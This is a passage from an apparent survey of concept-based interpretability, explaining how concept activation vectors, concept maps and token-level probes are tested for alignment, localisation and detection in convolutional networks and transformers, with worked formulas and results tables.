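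One test replaced the backgrounds of the test photos with random images that don't contain the concept, so a horse might appear in a kitchen. If a CAV relies on a background feature such as grass, its accuracy should fall.

Another test used the version of the concept map that sums to the concept score. The segmentation score is the share of the map's positive values that lies inside the true mask:

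$$\text{segmentation score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}^{(n)}\,\max(0,\phi_{ij}^{(n)})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\phi_{ij}^{(n)})}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 where the mask marks the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the map's value at position $(i,j)$. If the positive values in a map add up to 12, and those on the horse add up to 3, the photo scores 0.25.

The results below are averages over five runs. (They put the ordinary CAV's accuracy at 83%, slightly above the 81% in the false-positive experiment.)

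| CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of the map inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
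| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

With random backgrounds, the classifier CAV's accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely better than guessing. The mask-trained CAV lost only 4 points, but its accuracy on ordinary images was just 0.633. Training with masks therefore makes a CAV depend less on the background but considerably less accurate on ordinary images. The pooled mixed CAV is a reasonable compromise, because it matches the best accuracy on ordinary images and comes close to the mask-trained CAVs on random backgrounds.

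The random backgrounds may also lower the accuracy of a well-aligned CAV. The concept score adds up evidence from every position, and some objects cover as little as 1% of the photo, so a kitchen can affect the score more than the small horse in it. The cut-out edges also look unnatural, as do the black squares used for occlusion. The differences between the CAVs are therefore more informative than how far each one's accuracy falls.

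A simple baseline for the segmentation scores is a map with the same positive value everywhere, which would score the share of the photo that the object covers. If the objects covered 16% of the photo on average, this map would score 0.16, about the same as the classifier CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give only the minimum coverage, 1%, and not the average, so it is unclear how far 0.161 or even 0.231 is above this baseline.

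In every row of the table, more than three quarters of the positive evidence lay outside the object. Some of it may still come from the horse, because positions beside the horse also depend on its pixels.

The mask-trained CAV has an advantage on the segmentation score because it was trained to match masks. A high score also doesn't mean that the CAV represents the whole concept. For cars, the mask-trained CAV responded to shiny metal all over the bodywork, while the classifier CAV responded to wheels and the road beneath them. Responding to shiny metal raises the score because the metal lies inside the mask, even though other objects, such as kettles, are also shiny.

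### Why a robustness of 0.94 is not impressive

The third test altered each photo in ways that don't add or remove a horse: flipping it, turning it grey, adding noise or replacing the background. An aligned CAV should give nearly the same concept score before and after. If Δz is the change in the activations and v has length 1, the robustness is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_n|}{\|\Delta z_n\|}$$

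R is 1 if the activations move at right angles to the CAV and 0 if they move exactly along it. When the background changed, R was 0.938 for the classifier CAV, 0.908 for the difference of means and 0.990 for the mask-trained CAV. For the other three changes, R was above 0.96 for every CAV.

A high R is not evidence of alignment, because almost any vector would get values like these. In a space with 100,352 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a random vector would score about 0.997.

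The test is still useful for comparing CAVs. A new background moved the activations about six times as far along the classifier CAV as along the mask-trained one, relative to the size of the change (0.062 versus 0.010).

### What pooling changed

With one weight per channel, every kind of CAV in the table became more accurate on both ordinary photos and random backgrounds. The share of the map inside the mask also rose, except for the mask-trained CAV, where it fell from 0.231 to 0.225.

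The concept maps showed the "building" CAV responding to the upper corners, but other visualisations hardly showed this. If the CAV were simply detecting sky there, it should highlight the whole sky, not just a corner.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that padding causes CAVs to respond to the corners. Convolutional layers add a border, usually of zeros, around their input, so activations near the edge differ from those in the middle, and the network can encode where something is. Pooled CAVs responded to the corners much less, but still responded to them somewhat. Pooling prevents a CAV from giving a corner its own weight, but a channel that is active mainly in the corners can still have a large weight.

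### The same concept in different layers

Even a well-aligned CAV applies only to one layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether two CAVs for the same concept in different layers can have the same effect on the network. Write f for the part of the network between the two layers. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(z_1 + v_1) = f(z_1) + v_2$$

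A step along the first CAV has to produce exactly a step along the second. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats every time the activations move by $v_1$. Real networks are very unlikely to have this form.

In a ResNet50, the best $v_2$ found for a stripes CAV from the previous layer still did not match it exactly. Ordinary CAVs came closer than random vectors did, so the two layers' vectors for stripes are related but not equivalent.

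The choice of layer can reverse a TCAV conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of images that each contain several shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions. In a network trained on Elements, CAVs for "cross" were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score showed a positive influence of crosses in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

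To find out how common such conflicts are, they counted the share p of layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs, and computed

$$\text{consistency} = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

The consistency is 1 if all four layers are above the average and 0.5 if three are. The mean consistency was 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet50, so the layers usually agreed, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less.

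Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found something similar for dogs. In most layers, a small step along the dog CAV raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time. In several late layers, however, dog breeds did not stand out from other classes, even though concepts are generally easier to separate in later layers. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy can therefore be a mistake. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, and the same applies to concept maps.

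### Overlap with other concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to another concept. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In the third, all triangles and only triangles were red, and the two CAVs were almost identical.

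Even the mild association in the second version made the TCAV scores misleading. One class was "striped triangles" of any colour. TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The score for red was high because the red CAV partly represented triangles.

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often pointed in opposite directions. A CAV for "red" then also represents "not blue" and "not green", so in a concept map for red, a blue object could count as evidence against red, even with a red object beside it.

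Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether the cosine similarities between related CAVs match what one would expect. They tried this on a network that recognises melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Doctors had labelled photos of skin lesions for features such as blood vessels, which could be regular, irregular or absent.

With random photos as negatives, the CAVs for these features were only 50–65% accurate. Using photos without the feature as negatives raised the accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAV for regular vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular vessels (0.11), although the two are opposites.

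The likely reason is that both CAVs shared the same negatives, photos without blood vessels. The presence of vessels was enough to distinguish either group from these photos, so neither CAV had to capture whether the vessels were regular. To train a CAV that captures regularity, an engineer could use photos of irregular vessels as negatives for photos of regular ones.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores had no clear meaning, because the CAVs did not seem to represent the features they were named after. The scores looked convincing because many were consistent across layers, and irregular features raised the score for melanoma, as doctors would expect. A result that agrees with medical knowledge does not therefore show that a CAV is aligned.

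### Dependence on position

If an engineer's striped objects are all on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by computing the length of the CAV's weights at each position of the grid:

$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{k,i,j}^2}$$

A position with the weights 3 and 4 has a length of 5, and one with the weights 0.3 and 0.4 has a length of 0.5, so the CAV depends far more on the first. CAVs trained on examples with the concept on only one side had lengths close to zero on the other side. With examples spread over the whole picture, the lengths were even on average, but an individual CAV could still depend more on some positions than others.

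In the melanoma network, the CAV for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top of the photo, although borders can be dark on any side. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the CAV on randomly flipped examples. This raised its accuracy but hardly changed its reliance on the top, so flipping does not guarantee a CAV that works equally well across the whole photo.

A CAV's dependence on position can also be useful. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from the random baseline. The network therefore used the position of the stripes. A pooled CAV can't be used to test this, because its weights are the same at every position.

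### The dispute over differences of means

Visual-TCAV and ConEx build their maps from difference-of-means vectors, so the maps depend on how well these vectors align with the concept. In the table above, these vectors had the lowest accuracy on random backgrounds and the smallest share of the map inside the mask. But *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) found that they match a concept's true direction better than vectors from classifiers do. The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of disturbance.

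A classifier uses any channel that helps separate the photos, even one unrelated to the concept. Suppose stripes raise channel 1 by 1 and leave channel 2 unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Brightness varies from photo to photo and shifts both channels by the same amount, with or without stripes. A classifier can therefore subtract part of channel 2 from channel 1 to reduce the effect of brightness.

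If brightness and each channel's own noise both have a variance of 0.5, the best vector is (1, −0.5). It reduces the variance of the concept score from 1 to 0.75 without changing how much stripes raise the score. This CAV detects stripes better than the true direction does, but it points 27 degrees away from that direction. In its concept map, a response in channel 2 counts as evidence against stripes, although channel 2 doesn't respond to stripes.

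The difference of means avoids this error, because brightness is equally common in both sets and cancels out. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise doesn't shift the difference of means on average if the noise is independent of the concept. Grass is not independent of horses. If the effects of the concept and of everything else simply add up, the difference of means is

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = s + (d^+ - d^-)$$

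where s is the shift caused by the concept, and $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the average effects of everything else in the two sets of photos. Suppose a horse shifts the activations by (1, 0) and grass shifts them by (0, 1). If 90% of the horse photos and 10% of the others show grass, the difference of means is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees off.

More photos of the same kind don't improve a difference of means, because they only make the averages more precise. Adding a few photos of horses on a beach hardly changes the averages either, whereas a classifier can learn from them that grass is not a reliable sign of a horse. In experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, classifier CAVs became more accurate as the number of training photos grew to 250 per class, but differences of means did not.

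Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add or remove. They wrote timestamps on photos of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped single parts of the computer-generated FunnyBirds. For each input, they subtracted the activations without the concept from those with it and treated the result as the true direction. They measured alignment as the average cosine similarity between these directions and the CAV.

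The difference of means was better aligned than an SVM in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets, while the SVM better separated inputs with and without the concept. Timestamps aren't tied to particular scenery, and the other parts of each bird varied at random. The experiment therefore tested how robust a CAV is to unrelated variation, but not whether a CAV for "horse" would also represent the grass that often appears with horses.

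The same limit applies to the maps. For wings and beaks in FunnyBirds, maps made with differences of means picked out the right part, while those made with SVMs were noisy. These maps were made by multiplying the CAV by the gradient, so they showed sensitivity rather than presence. De Santis and colleagues placed their coloured tags at random, so their clean maps are weak evidence that Visual-TCAV can separate a horse from a meadow. The limit affects ConEx less because it averages only activations from inside the outlined regions, although those activations still depend partly on the surroundings.

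The negatives used in a difference of means should therefore match the positives in everything except the concept. If meadows are equally common in the photos with and without horses, grass largely cancels out of the difference.

Pahde and colleagues say that classifiers may be better for detection. A classifier could detect a horse and a difference of means could locate it, but the two vectors may use different evidence. The map would then not explain the detection score.

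### Checks before trusting a map

None of the tests above is sufficient alone, but most are cheap. Before relying on a map for "horse", an engineer should:

1. Measure accuracy separately for horses on grass, horses elsewhere, grass without horses, and photos with neither. An average over all the photos can hide a complete failure on horses elsewhere if there are few of them.
2. Look at the photos without horses that have the highest concept scores. If they mostly show meadows, add them to the negatives and train again.
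3. Draw masks on some test photos and compare the share of the map inside them with the area they cover. A map that does no better than the area hasn't located anything.
4. Make maps for photos without horses, using the same scale. Bright areas there show what else the CAV responds to.
5. Compare the CAV with those for grass, saddles and cows. A high similarity to "grass" is a warning, while some similarity to "cow" is to be expected.
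6. Repeat the procedure with other example photos, with flipped photos and in neighbouring layers, and trust only what recurs.

The engineer can also test whether the concept affects the output by comparing its effect with those of random CAVs. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes random CAVs by shuffling the labels of the example photos. It counts a concept as significant only if its effect is larger than nearly all of the random ones.

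Pfau and colleagues tested concepts that should be irrelevant, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. TCAV's t-test found all of them significant, while the shuffling test found none significant after correcting for multiple tests. However, Pfau and colleagues chose these controls by intuition, and shuffling only protects against chance patterns. Shuffling breaks the label's link to grass as well as to horses, so a vector that detects grass instead of horses could still pass.

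More example photos make the CAV more stable, but not necessarily its TCAV score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a concept has almost no influence, tiny changes in the CAV can switch the sign of the derivative.

Schnoor and colleagues replace TCAV's count of positive derivatives with a smooth function, so an input with a derivative near zero counts about half as much as one with a large positive derivative. An engineer who uses the original score should check whether the derivatives are clearly different from zero before interpreting their signs.

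These checks also assume that nobody has tampered with the network or the examples, because people can deliberately manipulate CAV explanations.

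## 2025–2026: detection and localisation in transformers, for images and text

The concept maps described so far come from convolutional networks. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image, and in every layer it holds one list of activations per token. A CAV for a transformer has one weight for each value in that list, so every token gets its own concept score:

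$$s_i = v \cdot z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of activations for token i. The same v applies to all tokens, as with a pooled CAV. An engineer can make a concept map by placing each patch's score at the patch's position in the photo, or by colouring the words of a text by their scores.

Attention makes such a map harder to interpret. In each layer, every token computes a weighted average of information from other tokens and adds it to its own activations. The weights depend largely on what the tokens contain, so a patch of sky can, in a single layer, take in information about a dog at the opposite edge of the photo. The patch can then score high for "dog" because its activations carry information about that distant dog. In a convolutional network, information spreads from neighbour to neighbour instead.

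In language models such as Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the sentence "The harbour was quiet until he slammed the door in a rage", the model's representation of "harbour" can't reflect the anger that comes later, but its representation of a full stop at the end can. A heatmap might therefore mark the full stop as angry.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) account for this leakage in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They collect scores for tokens without a concept only from inputs that don't contain the concept anywhere.

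### From many scores to one decision

To decide whether a photo contains a dog, the engineer has to turn hundreds of token scores into a single number. There are four common rules:

- The mean averages all the token scores.
- The last-token rule uses only the final token. This makes sense in a language model, where the final token can draw on the entire text. In an image, the final token is just the patch in the bottom right corner.
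- The summary-token rule uses an extra token that many image transformers add to represent the whole input. It needs its own CAV, because its activations differ from those of the patches, and its score gives no map.
- The maximum takes the highest token score.

The choice between the mean and the maximum corresponds to the choice between total and peak for feature maps. "Max pooling" can mean taking the highest token score, or taking the maximum of each activation across tokens and then scoring the result. These can give different results, whereas with the mean the order makes no difference. For example, two tokens with activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) score 4 and −4 with the CAV (1, −1), so the highest score is 4. Taking the maximum of each activation first gives (4, 4), which scores 0. Goldberg and colleagues take the maximum of the scores, while Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand pool the activations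 before applying a probe in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026).

The maximum also depends on the length of the input. If each token without the concept has a chance p of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false detection among n tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For p = 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 tokens and 55% for 800. The real figures will differ because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Still, a threshold chosen on short reviews will probably cause too many false detections in long essays.

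### Most of a concept's tokens look ordinary

Goldberg and colleagues found that most tokens inside a concept's region score no higher for that concept than tokens from inputs without it. In one photo, a dog appears in a car's wing mirror, and many patches of the car score no higher for "car" than the background does. The maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the dog, although there is no person in the photo.

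The researchers set a threshold that only 2% of tokens without the concept exceed, then measured the share of tokens inside the concept's region that exceed it. In photos labelled for materials such as wood and metal, this share rose through the network's early layers and levelled off in the middle ones. Even at its highest, it averaged only about 40%. But a few tokens scored far above the rest, and most photos with the concept had at least one token above the threshold.

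Having one token above that mark doesn't distinguish photos with the concept from photos without it, because an image without the concept that has 256 patches will have about five such tokens on average. Detection needs a stricter threshold. Goldberg and colleagues choose one for each concept and call the tokens above it SuperActivators.

### How attention could create a few high scores

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own way of distributing attention. Goldberg and colleagues analyse a head that is aligned with a concept: it directs tokens with high concept scores towards each other and writes the concept back into them. If nothing else in the layer affects the scores, they change from one layer to the next as follows:

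$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The constant γ sets how strongly the concept steers attention, and λ sets how much the head writes back.

In an example with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, eight of ten tokens have a score of 0, one has 1 and one has 2. A token with score 0 attends equally to all ten and gains their average, 0.3. The tokens with scores 1 and 2 attend more to the high-scoring tokens and gain 0.57 and 0.97. The new scores are 0.3, 1.57 and 2.97. The lower gap grows from 1 to 1.27 and the upper gap from 1 to 1.39, so the top token's lead increases.

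Goldberg and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gap Δ between any two tokens becomes

$$\Delta^{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V)\,\Delta$$

where $\bar V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the range between the two tokens. It is positive unless all the scores are equal, so every gap grows. Gaps at the top grow faster than those in the middle if the attention-weighted scores have a long upper tail, with many low values and a few high ones.

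Eventually the high-scoring tokens attend almost entirely to the top token, and they all gain the same amount. If two tokens with scores of 10 and 8 both gain 10, they end up at 20 and 18. The gap is still 2, but the lower score has risen from 80% to 90% of the higher one. After many layers, the high scores would be nearly equal in relative terms. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers to reach this stage, and that interference from the rest of the network delays it further.

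They also looked for such heads in real networks and found at least one for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six. They then switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most aligned, and measured the gap between the top 5% of token scores and the middle ones. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, the gap shrank more than when they removed heads in random order. The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

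This is good evidence that aligned heads help to separate the top scores, but not that those scores are correct, because the equation doesn't depend on whether a token belongs to the concept. If a shadow scored high for "dog" in an early layer, an aligned head would amplify that score too. The theory also requires some tokens to stand out from the start, and Goldberg and colleagues don't explain why they do. The equation lets every token attend to every other, but models like Llama don't let text tokens do this.

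### Detection with the highest score

To test whether the top tokens are reliable, Goldberg and colleagues compared the maximum with the other rules on three sets of photos and three of text. The datasets include labels for which patches or words belong to each concept. They tuned every rule in the same way, choosing the layer and threshold that worked best for each concept on separate validation data.

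They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) with recall R (the share of inputs with the concept that the method detects):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows the results for CAVs from linear classifiers in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which accepts images and text. One alternative was to ask the model directly whether the concept was present.

| Dataset | Highest token score | Best alternative |
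|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects in photos) | 0.83 | 0.69 (asking the model) |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.82 | 0.71 (mean) |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 (mean) |
| PERSUADE (arguments in school essays) | 0.64 | 0.55 (summary) |
| El Capitan (topics in software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.58 (summary) |
| GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) | 0.45 | 0.35 (summary) |

The maximum came first in all six. It had the highest average F1 in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and vector type, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one kind of vector. The size of its lead depends partly on the alternatives. The model was asked one fixed question, and only the answer "Yes" counted as a detection, so a better prompt or a newer model might narrow the gap on COCO.

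These language models have no summary token, so for the text "summary" Goldberg and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens and trained a separate CAV on the averages. The comparison on text is therefore mostly between the maximum and two kinds of average. To make the position of the emotion known in the GoEmotions test, they had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with neutral sentences. This favours the maximum, because neutral sentences dilute an average but need not lower the maximum.

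An F1 of 0.45 is also low in absolute terms. If precision and recall are equal, more than half of the detected emotions are wrong and more than half of the real ones are missed. The maximum is the best of these rules for emotions, but it isn't reliable enough to detect emotions in a single comment.

The exception was a seventh dataset, of sarcastic posts, where the maximum did best in only one of eight combinations and the last token or the summary usually did better. Goldberg and colleagues suspect artefacts from the way they generated the texts but say the cause is unclear. Another possible reason is that sarcasm often depends on how a whole sentence fits its context, so no single word carries enough evidence.

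### How much of the tail to use

The maximum could work well even if most of a concept's tokens were easy to recognise, so Goldberg and colleagues tested how few of them are reliable. They set the threshold so that only a fraction δ of the tokens inside the concept's region exceeded it, and measured F1 for each δ. For most concepts, detection was best when δ was between 5% and 10%, and worsened as δ increased further.

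It may seem surprising that a detector can ignore 90% of a concept's tokens. But it needs only one token to exceed the threshold. If a dog covers 20 patches and each has an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

For a dog that covers five patches, the chance of detection is only 41%. Lowering the threshold would catch more small dogs but also flag tokens from the many patches without dogs, so this rule is likely to remain weak on small objects.

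In later layers, the best fraction was between 10% and 30% for many image concepts. With vectors from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe each activation with a few active features, F1 was about the same for all fractions, probably because the autoencoders' training already suppresses weak responses.

All these thresholds require labelled data. Goldberg and colleagues also tried a fixed δ of 10% for every concept, which still beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, including COCO, where it scored 0.80. On PERSUADE it scored 0.52, below the 0.55 of the averaged summary. The fixed fraction still needs labels, because the engineer has to know which tokens belong to the concept to find the top 10% of them.

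Goldberg and colleagues also tested a method that needs labels only for whole photos. They grouped token activations into clusters without using labels, then chose the cluster that best detected each concept on the validation photos. With vectors from these clusters and the maximum, F1 on COCO was 0.73, clearly below 0.83 but above the 0.69 for asking the model.

### Locating a concept from its strongest tokens

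Because only a few of a dog's patches score high, a map of the SuperActivators alone would show a handful of scattered dots. Goldberg and colleagues use these tokens as a starting point for finding the rest of the dog:

1. They collect the tokens in the photo whose scores exceed the detection threshold.
2. They average the activations of these tokens to get a target, $\mu(x)$, that applies only to this photo.
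3. They use an attribution method to estimate how much each patch contributes to the similarity between the photo's tokens and the target.

Written out for any target t, the quantity that the attribution method explains is

$$F(x, t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(z_i(x),\, t\big)$$

The target t is usually the CAV itself, v. But a CAV for "person" has to fit all the people in the training photos, while $\mu(x)$ describes how the network represents the people in this photo. Goldberg and colleagues tested both v and $\mu(x)$ as targets with nine attribution methods, including the gradient and occlusion techniques that earlier researchers had applied to convolutional networks.

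They again used F1, here to measure the overlap between the highlighted patches and human-drawn masks. For Llama on COCO, the local target matched or beat the CAV with all nine methods, with gains of up to 0.06. The best result, 0.55 compared with 0.49 for the CAV, came from SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a patch to many combinations of the others.

They also tested the simplest map, the raw token scores. The next table compares it with LIME, one of the nine methods, using CAVs from linear classifiers.

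| Photos and model | Raw token scores | LIME, CAV as target | LIME, local target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Llama | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| COCO, CLIP | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Pascal, Llama | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Pascal, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In three of the four rows, the raw scores match the masks better than LIME does with either target. For Llama on COCO, they beat all nine attribution methods. With a good CAV, the raw map is therefore the better one to try first, and it needs only one forward pass and no local target. The extra attribution step is more useful when the CAV is poor. With the clustered vectors in Llama, the raw map scored 0.42 on COCO, while LIME with the local target scored 0.52.

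Comparing each token directly with the local target doesn't help either. For Llama on COCO, the resulting map scored 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the raw scores. The strongest tokens for "person" probably also represent other things, such as a coat or the light on a face, and their average keeps any of these that they share. The CAV ignores more of them because it comes from a classifier trained to separate people from everything else.

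Localisation was harder in text. When Goldberg and colleagues used the CAV as the target for counterclaims and rebuttals in the PERSUADE essays, the nine methods reached an F1 of only 0.25 to 0.40. The local target again matched or improved on each of these scores, but an engineer should still expect to learn only roughly where a passage begins and ends.

### What the localisation scores leave out

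The comparison between the two targets covers only inputs that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator, because inputs without a SuperActivator have no local target. This excludes the concepts that the detector missed, many of which may be small or unusual and therefore hard to locate.

False detections are missing too. If a photo of a dog wrongly exceeds the threshold for "person", the local target is an average of dog patches, and the map would probably outline the dog neatly and label it "person". A neat map from this method is therefore not evidence that the detection was correct.

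Goldberg and colleagues also report higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores for the local target with every method and dataset. Here the two tests track the quantity being explained instead of the probability of a class. That quantity is similarity to the CAV for one map and similarity to $\mu(x)$ for the other. If they scored each map against its own target, the two maps' scores measure different things.

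The local target would then have an unfair advantage on insertion, because it is an average of the photo's own tokens and will tend to resemble them. This doesn't readily explain its lower deletion scores, which may reflect a real advantage. A fair comparison would remove patches in the order each map gives and measure how fast the same concept score falls.

### Do transformers keep track of place?

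*ConEx*, by contrast, argues that vision transformers lack the spatial correspondence needed for localised concept maps, and it produces maps only for convolutional networks. It still builds CAVs for transformers, by averaging intermediate-layer activations over the patches that overlap a segmented region. It describes the choice of an intermediate layer as a balance between spatial detail and abstract meaning.

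The results on COCO and Pascal suggest that the correspondence is weaker than in a convolutional network but far from absent. A useless map that marked every patch would have perfect recall, and its precision would be the share q of the photo that the concept covers, so its F1 would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1 + q}$$

A useless map would score 0.33 for a concept that covers a fifth of the photo. The raw maps score 0.59 to 0.67. A useless map would score that high only if the concepts covered 42% to 50% of each photo on average, which is unlikely for bottles, cups and noses. The patches' activations must therefore retain a good deal of information about their location.

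ConEx's own procedure also depends on this. If the patches over a heron's legs carried no more information about legs than other patches did, averaging them would not give a useful vector for "yellow legs". The disagreement is mostly about how precise a map has to be. An F1 of 0.65 may be enough to tell which object a CAV responds to, but not whether it responds to a heron's beak or its eye.

### Following a concept through a text

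Text also raises the question of when a concept appears and when it ends. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, a man announces that he is aiming for a million followers, and in the text without the concept, a woman posts that the followers need to see something.

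On these short texts, averaging the activations of all tokens worked better than using only the last token's in most layers of Llama-3-8B, though the difference shrank in the deeper layers. Averaging reached 87% accuracy even before the first layer, where each token's activations depend only on the token itself, so the probe can only use the choice of words. Some of the success of averaging may therefore come from words that GPT-4o tends to use for ambition.

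The result was different for longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. They applied the probe after every word, once to the latest token's activations and once to the average activations of all tokens so far. With the latest token, the output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards, but this pattern disappeared with the running average.

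A small calculation shows why. Suppose a story begins with 200 neutral tokens that each score −1, followed by 15 tokens about ambition that each score 4. The latest token scores 4, but the average is

$$\frac{200 \cdot (-1) + 15 \cdot 4}{215} \approx -0.65$$

and the probe still gives a negative answer. A running maximum would have the opposite fault. It would detect the ambition at once but stay at 4 for the rest of the story, long after the subject had changed.

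The published curve for ambition averages 50 stories and smooths the output over ten words. It shows a clear trend, but not how often the probe would miss a sentence in a single story. The output also can't mark the exact start of a concept, because the first words of a sentence about ambition may sound neutral and the model hasn't yet processed the rest.

Hazenoot and colleagues tested how well such methods measure the amount of a concept, using sentences from company reports and news articles that experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance topics. As in the story experiment, no single way of pooling the activations was always best. Using the last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental topics (95%), while taking the maximum of each activation did so for social (92%) and governance topics (86%).

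They then built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many sentences were about the topic. The probe on averaged activations tracked this number most closely, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 across four models and three topics. The pooling method that had been most accurate on single sentences had correlations of 0.61 to 0.89. A mean rises with each additional sentence about the topic, while a maximum may hardly change after the first strong one.

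The highest token score suits detecting whether a concept occurs anywhere in a text, the mean score suits estimating how much of the text deals with it, and the latest token's score suits checking whether it is present at that point. However, the evidence on estimating how much of a text deals with a concept comes from artificial paragraphs, and Hazenoot and colleagues had no human ratings of degree to compare their scores with.

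They also compared the probes with the models' own answers to a yes-or-no question about each sentence. The probes were more accurate in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 6.1 percentage points on average. This agrees with what Goldberg and colleagues found when they asked Llama about concepts. In both studies the probes learned from labelled examples, while the models were given only a question, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models couldn't report what they had detected.

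### A high token score and the next word

A token's concept score can also be high without affecting what a language model writes next. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. A model may encode the toxicity and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

To study this, they traced a probe's score at one token position back through the network. Their method replaces part of each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and estimates how much each feature contributes to the score. They then did the same for the model's next word and compared the two sets of features.

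In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that mattered only for the next word changed it every time but left the toxicity score almost unchanged, at 101.8. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

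Some of this contrast follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features, since each set excluded any feature important to the other. Many other features were important to both. Removing these shared features for toxicity lowered the probe's score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The model therefore uses some of the same features to represent toxicity and to choose its words.

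## 2019–2026: debugging a network with concepts found in its inputs

A concept gives an engineer a named explanation to test on other inputs, which a pixel heatmap does not. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of an ox "dalmatian" and a heatmap highlights the animal's flank. Several explanations fit that heatmap. "The network mistakes spotted animals for dalmatians" is more useful because it predicts similar mistakes on other spotted animals and fewer on plain brown oxen. The engineer can check this by collecting photos of both.

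De Santis and colleagues found the mistake with the ox in a classifier trained on ImageNet. Their method attributed more than half of the score for "dalmatian" to the concept "spotted".

### One wrong prediction, step by step

A full investigation of the ox photo would have seven steps:

1. Name candidate concepts. These should include features of the wrong class (spots), features of the right class (horns, hooves) and the surroundings (grass, a fence). An engineer who tests only spots can't find out that the network missed the horns.
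2. Check each CAV on unusual combinations, such as spotted cushions and plain white dogs. If the examples of spots include dalmatians, the CAV may partly represent the dog, and the explanation becomes circular.
3. Detect each concept by comparing its score for this photo with the threshold.
4. Locate it. The map for spots should highlight the coat and not the gravel under the hooves.
5. Measure the concept's contribution to both labels, "dalmatian" and "ox".
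6. Remove the concept from the photo or from the activations, and see whether the label changes.
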